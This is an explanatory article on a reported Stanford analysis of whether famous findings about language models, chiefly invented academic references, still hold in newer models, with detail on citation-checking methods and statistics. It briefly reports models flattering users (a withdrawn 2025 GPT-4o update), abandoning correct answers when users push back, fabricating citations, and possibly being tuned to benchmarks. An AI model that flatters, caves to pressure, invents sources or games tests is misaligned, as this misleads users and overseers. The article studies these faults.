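# Do new AI models still invent references? The Stanford analysis reported by Nature in November 2026

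## What did Nature report, and what counts as an invented reference?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Since they first came into wide use, they have had a reputation for citing books and articles that don't exist. In November 2026, the journal Nature reported an analysis in which the newest models almost never did this.

Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University ran the analysis that Nature reported, and put it online on 2 November as an interactive web page. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) examines how long published findings about large language models (LLMs) stay true. They took 50 widely cited findings and repeated the tests on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. One of the findings came from Walters and Wilder, who in 2023 asked ChatGPT for short literature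 reviews, searched for every work it cited, and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely produced fake citations, though some other models still did.

According to *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, UA.News' summary of Nature's article, Nature reported that new models never or almost never attribute information to nonexistent sources, and that many other undesirable traits weaken or disappear as developers update their models. In the same summary, Queen advised users not to hold overly fixed ideas about what such systems can and cannot do. (UA.News misspells the name as "Quinn". It is "Queen" on the Stanford page and in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a blog post from the day after publication.) Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University,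 cautioned in the summary that fabricated references in published papers have increased since 2023.

The news accounts say that "nearly half" of the tested traits have mostly disappeared, and one heading rounds this up to half. Queen and Zou class 22 of the 50 findings (44%) as expired, 34% as weakened, 16% as persisting and 6% as strengthened. "Expired" is a little weaker than "disappeared", since it means that a fifth or less of the original effect remains across the newer models, and a few models may still show the effect strongly.

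Nature's earlier coverage had been much gloomier. *Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (September 2025) quoted Mark Steyvers, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who said of OpenAI's progress, "I don't think we're anywhere near where we need to be". In April 2026 the journal ran a long feature on fake references spreading through the published literature. The November article differs from these partly because models have improved, and partly because "AI gets citations wrong" can refer to several different faults in several different systems.

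### The model and the chatbot

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Clubic's French explainer *Hallucinations de l'IA* says the network learns by processing enormous quantities of text and predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to narrow the gap, repeating this billions of times. The network learns grammar, facts, relations between concepts, and the forms in which people present information. Developers then train it further to answer users' questions. A bibliography entry, with its authors, year, title, journal and page numbers, is one of the forms the model has learned, and the model can fill it in whether or not the cited work exists.

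When a model presents false or unfounded output as valid, people usually call it a "hallucination". Clubic says the term misuses medical vocabulary and is handy but misleading, because the machine has no experiences and no intention to deceive.

A chatbot is the product people type into. The model is the part that writes the answers, and the company can replace it without renaming the product. When Walters and Wilder tested ChatGPT in 2023, it ran on GPT-3.5. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) noted that OpenAI had moved it to GPT-5.2 by February 2026. Губайловский's Russian account of the Stanford analysis, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), recalls that in April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days, after users complained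 that the chatbot lavishly praised every idea they had. Anyone who used ChatGPT throughout that month used two versions of the model under the same name.

So a claim like "ChatGPT invents references" was true when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, but whether it is true today depends on which model ChatGPT now uses.

Models change this often because developers keep training better ones and release them as they are ready. OpenAI alone released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarks that most releases are small improvements, but that occasionally one is enough to make something work that did not really work before. His example is from November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made coding agents (programs in which a model writes and runs software) reliable enough for daily use, where before they had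 made frequent mistakes.

Academic publishing is slower than this, and Reiter (2026) complains in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that by the time anyone reads a paper comparing language models, newer ones have probably replaced those it tested. Turner gives the example of a paper published in PLOS One in April 2026 that drew general conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Reiter does see a point in testing many models at once for shared behaviour, because a fault common to all of them is probably more than a quirk of one product. Unlike a test of one chatbot, a panel of 20 models can reveal that kind of pattern.

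### Three ways for a citation to go wrong

An invented reference is a citation of a work that does not exist. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), Nature's April feature, examines an AI-generated reference to "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", supposedly by Schleider, Abel and Weisz in volume 18 of the Annual Review of Clinical Psychology (2022). No such article exists, but the first author has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, the other two have written papers with that author, and some of the words in the title appear in the titles of their real papers. The volume number fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. Even the DOI, the unique identifier that publishers and preprint repositories assign to a work, begins like the journal's real DOIs, though it leads nowhere.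 Joe Shockman, who runs the citation-checking company Grounded AI, calls such references "Frankenstein" citations because the model has assembled them from parts of real ones.

A reference error is a citation of a real work with a wrong detail. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who hunts for fabricated papers, learned from a Google Scholar alert in early 2026 that a paper in a dentistry journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The reference listed the journal as Nature, where the work never appeared, and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac suspected a hallucination, and a co-author of the dentistry paper confirmed that the "corrupted citation" came from a language model's suggestion. In March the dentistry journal corrected the reference to cite the preprint.

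This reference is a borderline case. Its title only resembles the real one, so a strict checker could call it invented. It counts as an error only if one accepts that it was meant to cite the preprint. Most reference errors are simpler, such as a misspelled author's name or a wrong year, and people were making them long before language models existed.

An unsupported citation is harder to spot. The work exists and the details may all be right, but the work does not support the claim it is cited for. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a government-funded study of China's space industry whose sources included a Chinese government policy document on eye health. The study had errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. The journal retracted it, and the researcher received a three-year publishing ban. Few cases are that blatant. More often, the cited article is probably on the right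 subject but lacks the result attributed to it.

### How to tell that a work does not exist

When Nature's reporters checked suspicious citations by hand for the April feature, they first followed the link or DOI. If that failed, they searched the web, and if that failed too, they checked the archives of the journal that had supposedly published the work. They called a citation invalid only if the work was also missing from the archives, and reached no conclusion if they could not consult them.

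To check thousands or millions of references, checkers use databases. Crossref holds the records that publishers file when they register a DOI. PubMed indexes medical and life-science research, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar cover all fields, and Google Scholar has the broadest coverage. A checker can search them by title, author or identifier. A dead DOI is weak evidence that a reference is invented, because language models also attach made-up DOIs to genuine works, and some genuine references have no DOI. Finding the author is even weaker evidence that a reference is real. As Topaz explained in CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, an AI tool will sometimes credit a real researcher with research that does not exist, so a search for the name finds a real person with real papers. An AI app meant to polish one of Topaz's own manuscripts added a fake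 citation, which got past several layers of review before an editor caught it.

That leaves the title, which large audits mostly rely on. In an audit published in The Lancet, Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

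Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a longer procedure on 111 million references, and their intermediate results show how often references look invented for other reasons. Their program extracted each reference's title and found a close match for 95.1% of them in an index the researchers had built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, leaving 4.9% unmatched. When the researchers inspected the failures by hand, they found that most were either non-academic sources or titles the program had misread. They used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove the non-academic entries, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33%. Cleaning up the titles and searching again reduced it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the rest and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

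Some references still matched nothing, but so did some in 2020, before chatbots could have invented them. Those earlier cases came from formatting errors and works that the main databases do not index. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the unmatched rate from before language models came into use as the normal level of error, and count only the excess as invented. They do not judge whether any single reference was invented.

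That works for a trend, but a person has to check the references before accusing a particular paper. Nature's team examined the 100 publications that Grounded AI's software had ranked most suspicious out of more than 4,000, and confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them. In another 22, the references pointed to genuine publications. The other 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

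Title searches can also miss invented references. The rule about repeated citation would accept an invented reference that several papers had copied from one another. By design, a title search also doesn't detect the other two faults. A real title with the wrong year and a broken DOI passes, and so does an accurate reference to an article unrelated to the claim.

### What a model with no invented references can still get wrong

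The headline result covers only invented references. A model that no longer invents works can still get the details of real ones wrong, or cite them for claims they do not contain.

In an experiment described by Naddaf and Quill, Linardon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental-health disorders and checked all 176 references. Nearly 20%, or about 35, were fabricated. Of the roughly 140 that pointed to real publications, 45%, or more than 60, contained errors, often a wrong or invalid DOI. Faulty references to real works therefore outnumbered invented ones by nearly two to one. If GPT-4o had invented nothing and otherwise behaved the same, close to half of its references would still have contained errors. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well make fewer of these errors too, but that has to be measured separately from how often they invent references.

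The faults also affect the reader differently. A wrong DOI is mostly a nuisance, since the title still leads to the work. An invented reference wastes more time and may lend support to a false statement, but a search of a few minutes usually exposes it. An unsupported citation, such as the policy document on eye health, would pass any check that the work exists. Someone has to open the work and read it to find the fault, and people are less likely to do so once the obvious fakes are gone. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of an AI company, is not much reassured by falling hallucination rates, for a related reason. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), he calls these systems "plausibility engines", whose makers optimise for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, none of which is the same as truth.

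## How did the Stanford researchers test whether an old finding still holds?

For each of the 50 findings, Queen and Zou measured how much of the original effect remained in newer models. They plotted this amount against the models' release dates, fitted a trend line, and used the line's value on 30 September 2026 to judge whether the finding still held. For expired findings, they also estimated when the line had dropped to a fifth of the original effect.

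The procedure is simple, but it converts the results of 50 quite different experiments to one scale, and some of the apparent improvement could come from that conversion rather than from the models.

### Fifty famous findings

The findings come from scientific papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, according to UA.News. Nine are about reasoning, eleven about deception and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy), and ten about models acting as judges, reviewers and raters. Others cover long documents, cultural bias and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules).

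All 50 papers are widely cited, so they aren't a typical sample. Papers tend to attract citations when they show a model failing at something that looks easy. Developers read those papers too, and they will probably try to fix a fault that is famous enough to embarrass their company, while an obscure fault may go unfixed for years. Citations also take time to build up, so choosing by citations favours older papers, whose findings have had longer to expire. Both effects would raise the share of expired findings, so the 44% is not a reliable estimate of how much language-model research overall has gone out of date.

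The choice is easier to defend if the aim is to check what people believe about these models, since the famous findings are the ones people know. It also makes little difference to the result for references, which depends on only one of the 50 experiments.

The mix of subjects also affects the total. Of the 20 findings on reasoning, sycophancy and deception, 11 (55%) expired, compared with 11 of the other 30 (37%). Queen and Zou would probably have found a higher total if the set had included more reasoning tests and fewer tests of judging.

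### Twenty newer models, the same old prompts

The panel includes large and small models. Some are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model, while others are closed and available to outsiders only through the company's service. Queen and Zou tested each finding on every model in the panel, which makes 1,000 combinations.

The oldest panel model dates from July 2024, so the panel doesn't include GPT-3.5, which produced Walters and Wilder's 55%. For a finding that old, the starting value comes from the original paper and the later values from Stanford's reruns. The problem with findings from late 2025 is that many of the "newer" models are about as old as the ones in the paper, or older, because most of the panel's 26 months came before publication.

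Reusing the papers' prompts keeps the questions the same, so any change in the answers should come from the model. An earlier study by Zou shows how this method can mislead. In 2023, Zou, Lingjiao Chen of Stanford and Matei Zaharia of UC Berkeley compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4's success rate on a question about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two Princeton researchers who write about exaggerated claims for AI, examined the study and found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any ability. It now responded differently to certain prompts, so users had to change their wording slightly to get the same ability out of it.

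A model may also pass one version of a test and still fail another. Queen and Zou list "abandoning correct answers when challenged" among the expired findings. But a Russian news report from the same month, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026) ("AI loses up to 35% of its accuracy if the user argues about climate"), describes a test by University College London and UNESCO in which all 15 models gave in. The models first assessed common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main cause of climate change. The user then objected confidently over several rounds, and accuracy fell by 30–35%.

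The two tests may have used different models, and several rounds of argument could be harder to withstand than the challenge in the original paper. But in most cases the answer changed after the first objection, which was only a plain "I don't think that's right". It is therefore safest to apply "expired" only to the paper's own test, since one rerun can't show whether the fault has gone in general.

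### Could the models have seen the tests before?

Many of the papers had been public for months or years when developers trained the newer panel models. The training text may have contained their prompts, often with the right answers, and web pages mocking the mistakes. Researchers call this contamination. One prompt Губайловский cites is the well-known question of how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry". A model could answer "three" from memory without having become any better at counting letters.

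Training data can make this kind of difference. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) reports an experiment in which several models answered questions about medical treatments for which the official advice had changed. Accuracy rose sharply only in models whose training data was recent enough to include the new guideline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, with older data, did much worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all reached more than 90%. The models with newer data were also better in other ways, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of general ability. Still, GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-4o on these questions, despite being much stronger overall.

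Developers may also tune a model to well-known tests on purpose. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* (2026) reports that two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7-Thinking, usually keep up with the top models on other benchmarks but did badly on a new test of hallucinations. This raised the suspicion that their developers had optimised them for benchmark scores.

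There is some evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. Three of the 50 findings grew stronger in newer models and another eight persisted, although the papers describing them were just as public. If publishing a test were enough to remove a fault, these faults should have faded too.

That reply is only partly convincing, because memorising helps more with some tests than with others. A letter-counting question has one right answer, so a model that has seen it will pass, but a test of whether a model prefers its own writing has no answer to memorise. Queen and Zou describe the expired findings as mostly capability failures and the surviving ones as mostly matters of preference and judgment. Contamination would produce roughly the same split, but so would ordinary progress, since developers work hard on capabilities. New questions of the same type, such as counting letters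 in words other than "strawberry", would help to tell the two explanations apart.

The reference test is probably harder to pass with a memorized answer than the letter-counting test, because a request for a short literature review has no single right response. To avoid inventing works, a model would have to remember real ones on the topic. If models have learned more real bibliographies since 2023, that counts as an improvement, at least on the topics those bibliographies cover. Testing models on new topics would show how far the improvement extends.

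### Reproduction checks

Dividing a new result by an old one makes sense only if both experiments measure the same thing in the same way. Queen and Zou therefore also run reproduction checks, in which they rebuild the original experiment as closely as they can, ideally with the model that the paper tested, and see whether the published effect comes back. If it does, a smaller effect in a newer model is probably due to the model itself. If it doesn't, the difference may come from a stricter or more lenient grader, a missing instruction, or a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is.

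The ideal check is to repeat the experiment on the same model, but this is often impossible because companies withdraw old closed models and nobody outside has a copy. If the model is open-weight, anyone who saved the files can repeat the experiment years later.

Missing details are another obstacle. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check* (2026), audited 61 claims that 12 model developers had made in public documents about their own systems, using only the information released with them. Just 21%, about 13, were directly verifiable. Academic papers generally describe their methods more fully than company announcements do, so the figure doesn't carry over to the 50 findings. But anyone who rebuilds that many experiments from published descriptions will have to use judgment to fill some gaps, and the best way to test that judgment is to check the rebuilt experiment against the original result.

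### Turning an effect into a fraction

The 50 papers measured very different things. One counted fake citations, another wrong sums, another how often a model preferred one text to another. To compare them, Queen and Zou express each new result as a relative effect, which they write as e:

e = effect in the newer model ÷ effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the paper, and an e of 0 means it is gone. If the effect is simply the share of fake citations, Walters and Wilder's 55% corresponds to an e of 1, and the one-fifth line is 11%. A newer model could therefore still invent one reference in ten and fall within the range for "expired".

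The relative effect is therefore a poor measure of how serious a fault still is. Suppose models in the original papers failed one test 80% of the time and another 10% of the time, and newer models fail them 16% and 10% of the time. The first finding would count as expired and the second as persisting at full strength, even though the first fault is still more common. For a user deciding what to check, the actual failure rate matters more than whether the finding has expired.

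For preferences, the natural zero point is indifference. In an invented example, a paper finds that models choose AI-written abstracts over human ones 60% of the time, ten points above an even split. A newer model that chose them 52% of the time would have an e of 0.2, and one that chose them 47% of the time would have an e of −0.3. In the actual fitted trend, the preference for AI-written abstracts similarly reverses instead of just fading to zero. Queen and Zou class that finding as expired, which is fair, since the published claim no longer holds. But a model with a clear preference for human abstracts would still be a biased judge.

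The calculation also uses the paper's figure as its baseline, and that figure may have been too high from the start. Striking results are more likely to be published and cited, and some of them are striking partly by luck. If the real effect was 40% but the paper reported 50%, a rerun on the same model would give an e of about 0.8, and the finding would seem to have weakened though nothing had changed. This could easily blur the difference between "persists" and "weakened". It is much less likely to explain an expired finding, because overstatement alone would bring e down to 0.2 only if the paper had reported five times the real effect. A reproduction check on the original model would expose an error of that size.

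A flawed test is harder to catch, because it can give the same misleading result every time. 林 (2026), in *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* ("AI benchmarks may be inaccurate, Stanford points to problems with current methods"), reports on work by Oluwasanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who argues that benchmarks do not always measure what their makers claim. One example is BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias whose questions deliberately leave out information. A biased model that detects the omission can choose "don't know" and pass as unbiased, while an unbiased model that doesn't detect it may fail. As models get better at reading, their scores on such a test would improve even if their biases stayed the same, so a better score is weak evidence that bias has shrunk.

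Outright mistakes in tests seem to be less common. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that researchers evaluated thousands of benchmarks and concluded that 5% could have serious flaws. At that rate, two or three of the 50 findings would rest on a seriously flawed test, too few to change the overall result. Old tests can also make a fault appear to persist after it has gone. If the answer key is out of date, a newer model is marked wrong for giving the current answer.

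### From a trend line to a verdict

Queen and Zou plot each model's relative effect against its release date and fit a trend line. In the invented example below, a paper from the end of March 2024 reported an effect of 50%, and four later models showed effects of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Dividing these four effects by 50% gives the relative effects. The last column gives the height of the best-fitting straight line, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the four points.

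| Model's release date | Effect | Relative effect | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 31 May 2025 | 20% | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| 31 January 2026 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 30 September 2026 | 5% | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The line starts at 0.58 and falls by about 0.021 a month. It crosses 0.2 after just under 18 months, in late March 2026, about two years after the paper came out. On 30 September 2026 it is at 0.07, well below 0.2, so the finding has expired.

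The line doesn't pass exactly through the points. The third model was already at 0.2 in January, when the line was still at 0.24, and the line crossed the threshold about two months later. A straight line will also eventually fall below zero, which a failure rate can't do, and effects often shrink by a certain proportion rather than by a fixed amount. A curve that falls by the same percentage every month, fitted to the same four points, crosses in mid-January 2026 and ends at 0.11. This moves the crossing date ten weeks earlier but doesn't change the verdict. When a finding has clearly faded, the verdict therefore depends less on the choice of curve than the crossing date does.

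The other verdicts are based on the same number. A weakened finding has lost much of its original effect but is still above the one-fifth line, a persisting one has kept most of its effect, and a strengthened one now has a larger effect than it did originally. A finding at 0.19 has expired and one at 0.21 has only weakened, though no user would notice the difference. Moving the line to a quarter or a tenth might well shift some of the 22 expired findings or the 17 weakened ones into the other group, but the two groups would still total 39 of the 50 findings.

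### When one line covers very different models

A trend line describes the panel as a whole, so a finding can expire while a few models still show it strongly. For example, nine of ten models released around the end of September 2026 might have lost a fault completely while the tenth still has it at full strength. The average would then be 0.1 and the finding would have expired, although people using the tenth model would see no improvement.

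The share of invented references can vary widely between models. In an earlier test of 13 models, covered in ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어* ("AI agents are ruining academic papers: 'ghost citations' up 81%"), it ranged from 14% to 95%. For someone choosing a model, the individual results are more useful than the verdict on whether the fault is still typical of language models.

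Some of the spread comes from model size. On the hallucination test that The Decoder described, GPT-5-nano hallucinated in 85.1% of cases and the full-sized GPT-5 in 71.8%. Among the Claude models, the rate was 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus, the largest. The gap was even bigger on the hardest set of factual questions in the climate test by University College London and UNESCO, which covered how confident climate scientists are in various conclusions. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* reports that flagship models answered about 78% of these questions correctly and the smallest open-weight models 47%.

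A panel with both small and large models can show a trend even when neither kind has changed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fault always has a relative effect of 0.7 in small models and 0.1 in large ones. If four of the five oldest panel models are small, their average is 0.58. If only one of the five newest is small, their average is 0.22. The line would then fall steeply, and it would rise if the proportions were reversed.

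The best protection is to fit a separate line for each size class, or at least to spread small and large models evenly over the period. Turner describes the panel as covering both small open-weight and large frontier models, so the comparison is possible in principle. If the mix of sizes is reasonably even, including small models makes an "expired" verdict more convincing, because on most capability tests they would keep the line higher. If a fault has faded across such a panel, either it has faded in small models as well as large ones, or the large models have improved enough to outweigh the rest.

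### Dating the moment of expiry

For each expired finding, Queen and Zou estimate how long after publication the effect crossed into the expired range. These estimates can't be very precise, because 20 models over 26 months averages about one new model every six weeks. According to UA.News, the shortest-lived finding, that models overcomplicate simple maths problems, lasted about a month and a half. That is about the same as the average gap between models, so the figure depends heavily on the fitted line and probably means only that the finding expired very soon after publication.

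Early findings pose a different problem because the oldest model in the panel dates from July 2024. If a fault described at the start of 2023 had faded by the end of that year, no model in the panel would be old enough to show the decline. The researchers can only estimate a crossing date before July 2024 by extending the line backwards.

The measure also counts how long a finding holds from the date the paper comes out, but the fault existed before then, and the tested model may already be out of date. Axios gives the example of a study led by a Brown University researcher on the ethical risks of using AI for therapy, which relied on models such as GPT-3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. The PLOS One paper that Turner criticised for testing GPT-4o reached the journal in December 2025, after its experiments were finished, and appeared about four months later, in April 2026. A preprint in December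 would have made the finding last four months longer by this measure, even though the models would have been the same.

So the interval measures roughly how long a reader could have relied on the paper after it appeared, not how long the fault existed. That makes publication a sensible place to start.

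## How often do new models invent references on the 2023 test?

Leading models of 2026 invent hardly any references when given the same prompts as GPT-3.5, which invented 55% of its references in 2023. How reassuring this is depends on how hard the 2023 test was and whether the newer models could look things up while answering.

### The experiment of April 2023

Six earlier studies had measured how often ChatGPT cited works that don't exist, five in medicine and one in geography. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) covered a much wider range of subjects. Walters and Wilder drew up 42 questions of the kind that American students answer in first-year writing courses, on topics such as the health effects of e-cigarettes, the original purpose of Stonehenge, the effect of Brexit on the British economy and the origin of the idea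 of purgatory. They avoided specialised science, as such courses usually do.

In the first week of April 2023, they put each question to GPT-3.5 and to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before, in a new chat each time. The prompt began "I want you to act as an academic researcher" and asked for a paper of about 2,000 words, with a bibliography of at least five scholarly works. ChatGPT could not fit that much into one reply, so they typed "Please continue" to get the rest. They ignored anything it added after the first bibliography.

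This gave them 84 short literature reviews, none longer than 1,400 words, with 636 references in total. Twelve of GPT-3.5's 42 reviews cited fewer than five works. GPT-4 always cited at least five and averaged almost ten. ChatGPT presented five of the 84 as original studies rather than reviews, with invented methods and results.

Walters and Wilder then searched for all 636 works in Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, the library catalogue WorldCat, databases such as PubMed and Scopus, and the websites of journals and publishers. They accepted a work as real if they found one whose title and authors both matched, exactly or nearly. A real article with the wrong journal name therefore counted as a reference error, not an invention. Before declaring a work invented, they also looked through the journal issue where it should have appeared. These rules favour accepting a reference, so overly strict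 checking is unlikely to explain the high rate.

The invented references were hard to spot by eye. Every cited work was at least broadly relevant to the question, and only 2% of the invented articles were attributed to invented journals. Only one of the 84 reviews, written by GPT-3.5, included a note that its bibliography entries were samples and didn't represent actual sources.

### How GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared

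GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. The table combines these rates with the errors that Walters and Wilder found in references to real works. They counted substantive errors, such as a wrong author, year, journal or page number, but not formatting errors.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All references | 222 | 414 |
| Invented | 121 (55%) | 74 (18%) |
| Real, with at least one error | about 43 (20%) | about 82 (20%) |
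| Real, without such errors | about 58 (26%) | about 258 (62%) |

Among references to real works, the share with errors fell from 43% with GPT-3.5 to 24% with GPT-4. But GPT-4 invented far fewer references and cited many more real works, so real works cited with errors made up a fifth of all its references, the same share as with GPT-3.5.

Most of the mistakes were in the numbers. GPT-3.5 gave a wrong volume, issue or page number for 34% of the real articles and chapters it cited, and GPT-4 for 13%. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong year in 22% of its references to real works, and GPT-4 in 16%. For older works, ChatGPT often gave the date somebody put the text online instead of the original publication date.

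The rate of invention also varied with the type of work. GPT-3.5 invented 73% of the journal articles it cited but only 23% of the books. For GPT-4 the figures were 18% and 8%. Both models invented 70% of their book chapters, although GPT-3.5 cited only 10 chapters and GPT-4 only 23. The book that supposedly contained the chapter often didn't exist either.

Because of these differences, a model could lower its overall rate just by citing different types of work. If GPT-3.5 had cited only books, its rate would have dropped from 55% to 23% without any gain in reliability on books or articles. GPT-4 cited each type in roughly the same proportion as GPT-3.5, so its lower rate didn't come from a change in what it cited. With GPT-4's mix of works, GPT-3.5's overall rate would have been about 57%. For the newer models, a breakdown by type would show whether they have become reliable on chapters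 too or have mostly stopped citing them.

GPT-4's improvement is smaller when counted per review. The share of references that were invented was two thirds lower than for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works. Its average review therefore still contained 1.8 invented references, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5, a drop of about 40%.

The 55% figure looks like a sound starting point. With 222 references, chance alone could move it by about seven percentage points either way, or somewhat more if inventions cluster in particular reviews. Across the six earlier studies, ChatGPT invented 51% of 732 references. Their individual results ranged from 17% to 94%, so the rate clearly depended on the subject and the prompt, but 55% was not unusual for the ChatGPT of early 2023.

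The 55%, however, was the result for the free version. When the paper came out in September 2023, only subscribers paying $20 a month could use GPT-4. Queen and Zou quote only the 55% and leave out the result for GPT-4, the better of the paper's two models.

### The same prompts on newer models

When Queen and Zou repeated the test, the rate of invented references for the most capable models available was "at or approaching zero", according to Stephen Turner's blog post. Neither Turner nor Queen and Zou's summary of the case study gives a percentage for any single model, so the most precise description of GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is that they "rarely" invented references.

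A model could score zero on the 2023 test and still sometimes invent references. If it answers all 42 prompts with about ten references each, as GPT-4 did, the test produces about 420 references. A model that invents 0.7% of its references would have about a 5% chance of producing 420 with no inventions. The test can therefore distinguish a model that invents one reference in twenty from one that invents almost none, but it is too small to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from zero.

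The results also depend on how the references were checked. If each of the 20 models supplies just the five works the prompt demands, there are 4,200 references to look up, more than six times as many as Walters and Wilder checked. Automating at least some of that work would be the obvious choice. Automatic checkers tend to miss some real works, which makes a model look worse than it is. That mistake can't produce a rate near zero, which would be misleading only if the checker accepted poor matches too readily.

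Queen and Zou's summary doesn't name the models that still invent references. They are probably among the older and smaller ones, since the panel goes back to July 2024 and includes small models. Turner's near-zero result is for frontier models, and Губайловский also attributes the near-absence of invented references to the newest models. A low rate doesn't seem to require the largest models, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 is not Anthropic's largest.

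Open-weight models may also be over-represented among the failures. HalluHard, the hallucination test that The Decoder described, showed a persistent gap between closed and open models. But openness is separate from size, since some open-weight models are very large. If the models that fail are both small and open-weight, size alone could explain the failures.

Results from other tests can't settle this, because the rate depends so much on the test. GPT-4o invented nearly 20% of its references in the mental-health reviews that Linardon and colleagues checked. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* cites an experiment by McCavitt and colleagues in which the smaller GPT-4o mini invented only 7.9% of 2,556 references on hip fractures. This difference doesn't show that the smaller model is more reliable. Only the individual models' rates on the same 42 prompts would answer the question.

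Those prompts are also fairly easy, because people have written a great deal about Brexit, Stonehenge and e-cigarettes, and a model needs only five or ten real works on each. A near-zero rate here is good news for a first-year student. It is weaker evidence for a specialist, because tests on narrower subjects still find more inventions. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) mentions one such test, in which 26 models invented 55% of the medical references they had to supply. The match with the GPT-3.5 figure from 2023 is a coincidence, as the two tests asked for different things.

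### What "expired" means when the starting point is 55%

Queen and Zou list the invention of references among their 22 expired findings. If the relative effect is the ratio of the two rates, the threshold for expiry is 11%, a fifth of GPT-3.5's 55%.

The table below shows what several rates would mean for a list of ten references. The last column assumes that each reference has the same chance of being invented, regardless of whether the others are. In practice, invented references probably cluster on difficult topics, so lists without any would be somewhat more common than the table shows.

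| Share invented | Relative effect | Average number invented in a list of ten | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (GPT-3.5 in 2023) | 1 | 5.5 | over 99% |
| 18% (GPT-4 in 2023) | 0.33 | 1.8 | 86% |
| 11% (the expiry line) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 69% |
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10% |

A model right on the expiry line would still put at least one invented work into about two out of three lists, and no editor or teacher would call the problem solved at that rate. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that ChatGPT-5 invented 7.13% of its references in an orthopaedic test. Applying the same scale to that test would give a relative effect of 0.13, well within the expired range.

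The line is this high because the starting point, 55%, was so bad. Had Queen and Zou measured from GPT-4's 18% instead, the line would be 3.6%, and a model that invented 7% of its references would count only as weakened. The 55% is a natural choice because it is the figure most people remember from the paper and it describes the version of ChatGPT that anyone could use for free, but it makes "expired" easy to reach.

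When Walters and Wilder ran their experiment, five months before their paper appeared, GPT-4 already invented references at about a third of GPT-3.5's rate (18% compared with 55%). That 37-point gap was between two models available in the same week of April 2023. Since then, the best models have eliminated most or all of the remaining 18 points. This drop is smaller, but it matters more to users because it cuts the number of invented references in an average list of ten from nearly two to almost none.

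GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did far better than the expired verdict requires, but their result applies only to them and similar models. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop can't rely on either the result or the verdict. Turner sets a stricter standard, writing that "anything above 0.00% is too high", and only the most advanced models come close to meeting it.

### Could the models search the web?

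A model that can search the web while it answers can copy a reference from a page instead of reconstructing it from memory. Walters and Wilder describe the ChatGPT of 2023 as a text transformer, not an information retrieval system, so their results are best read as a test of memory. Neither Queen and Zou's summary of the case study nor Turner's post mentions whether the newer models had search.

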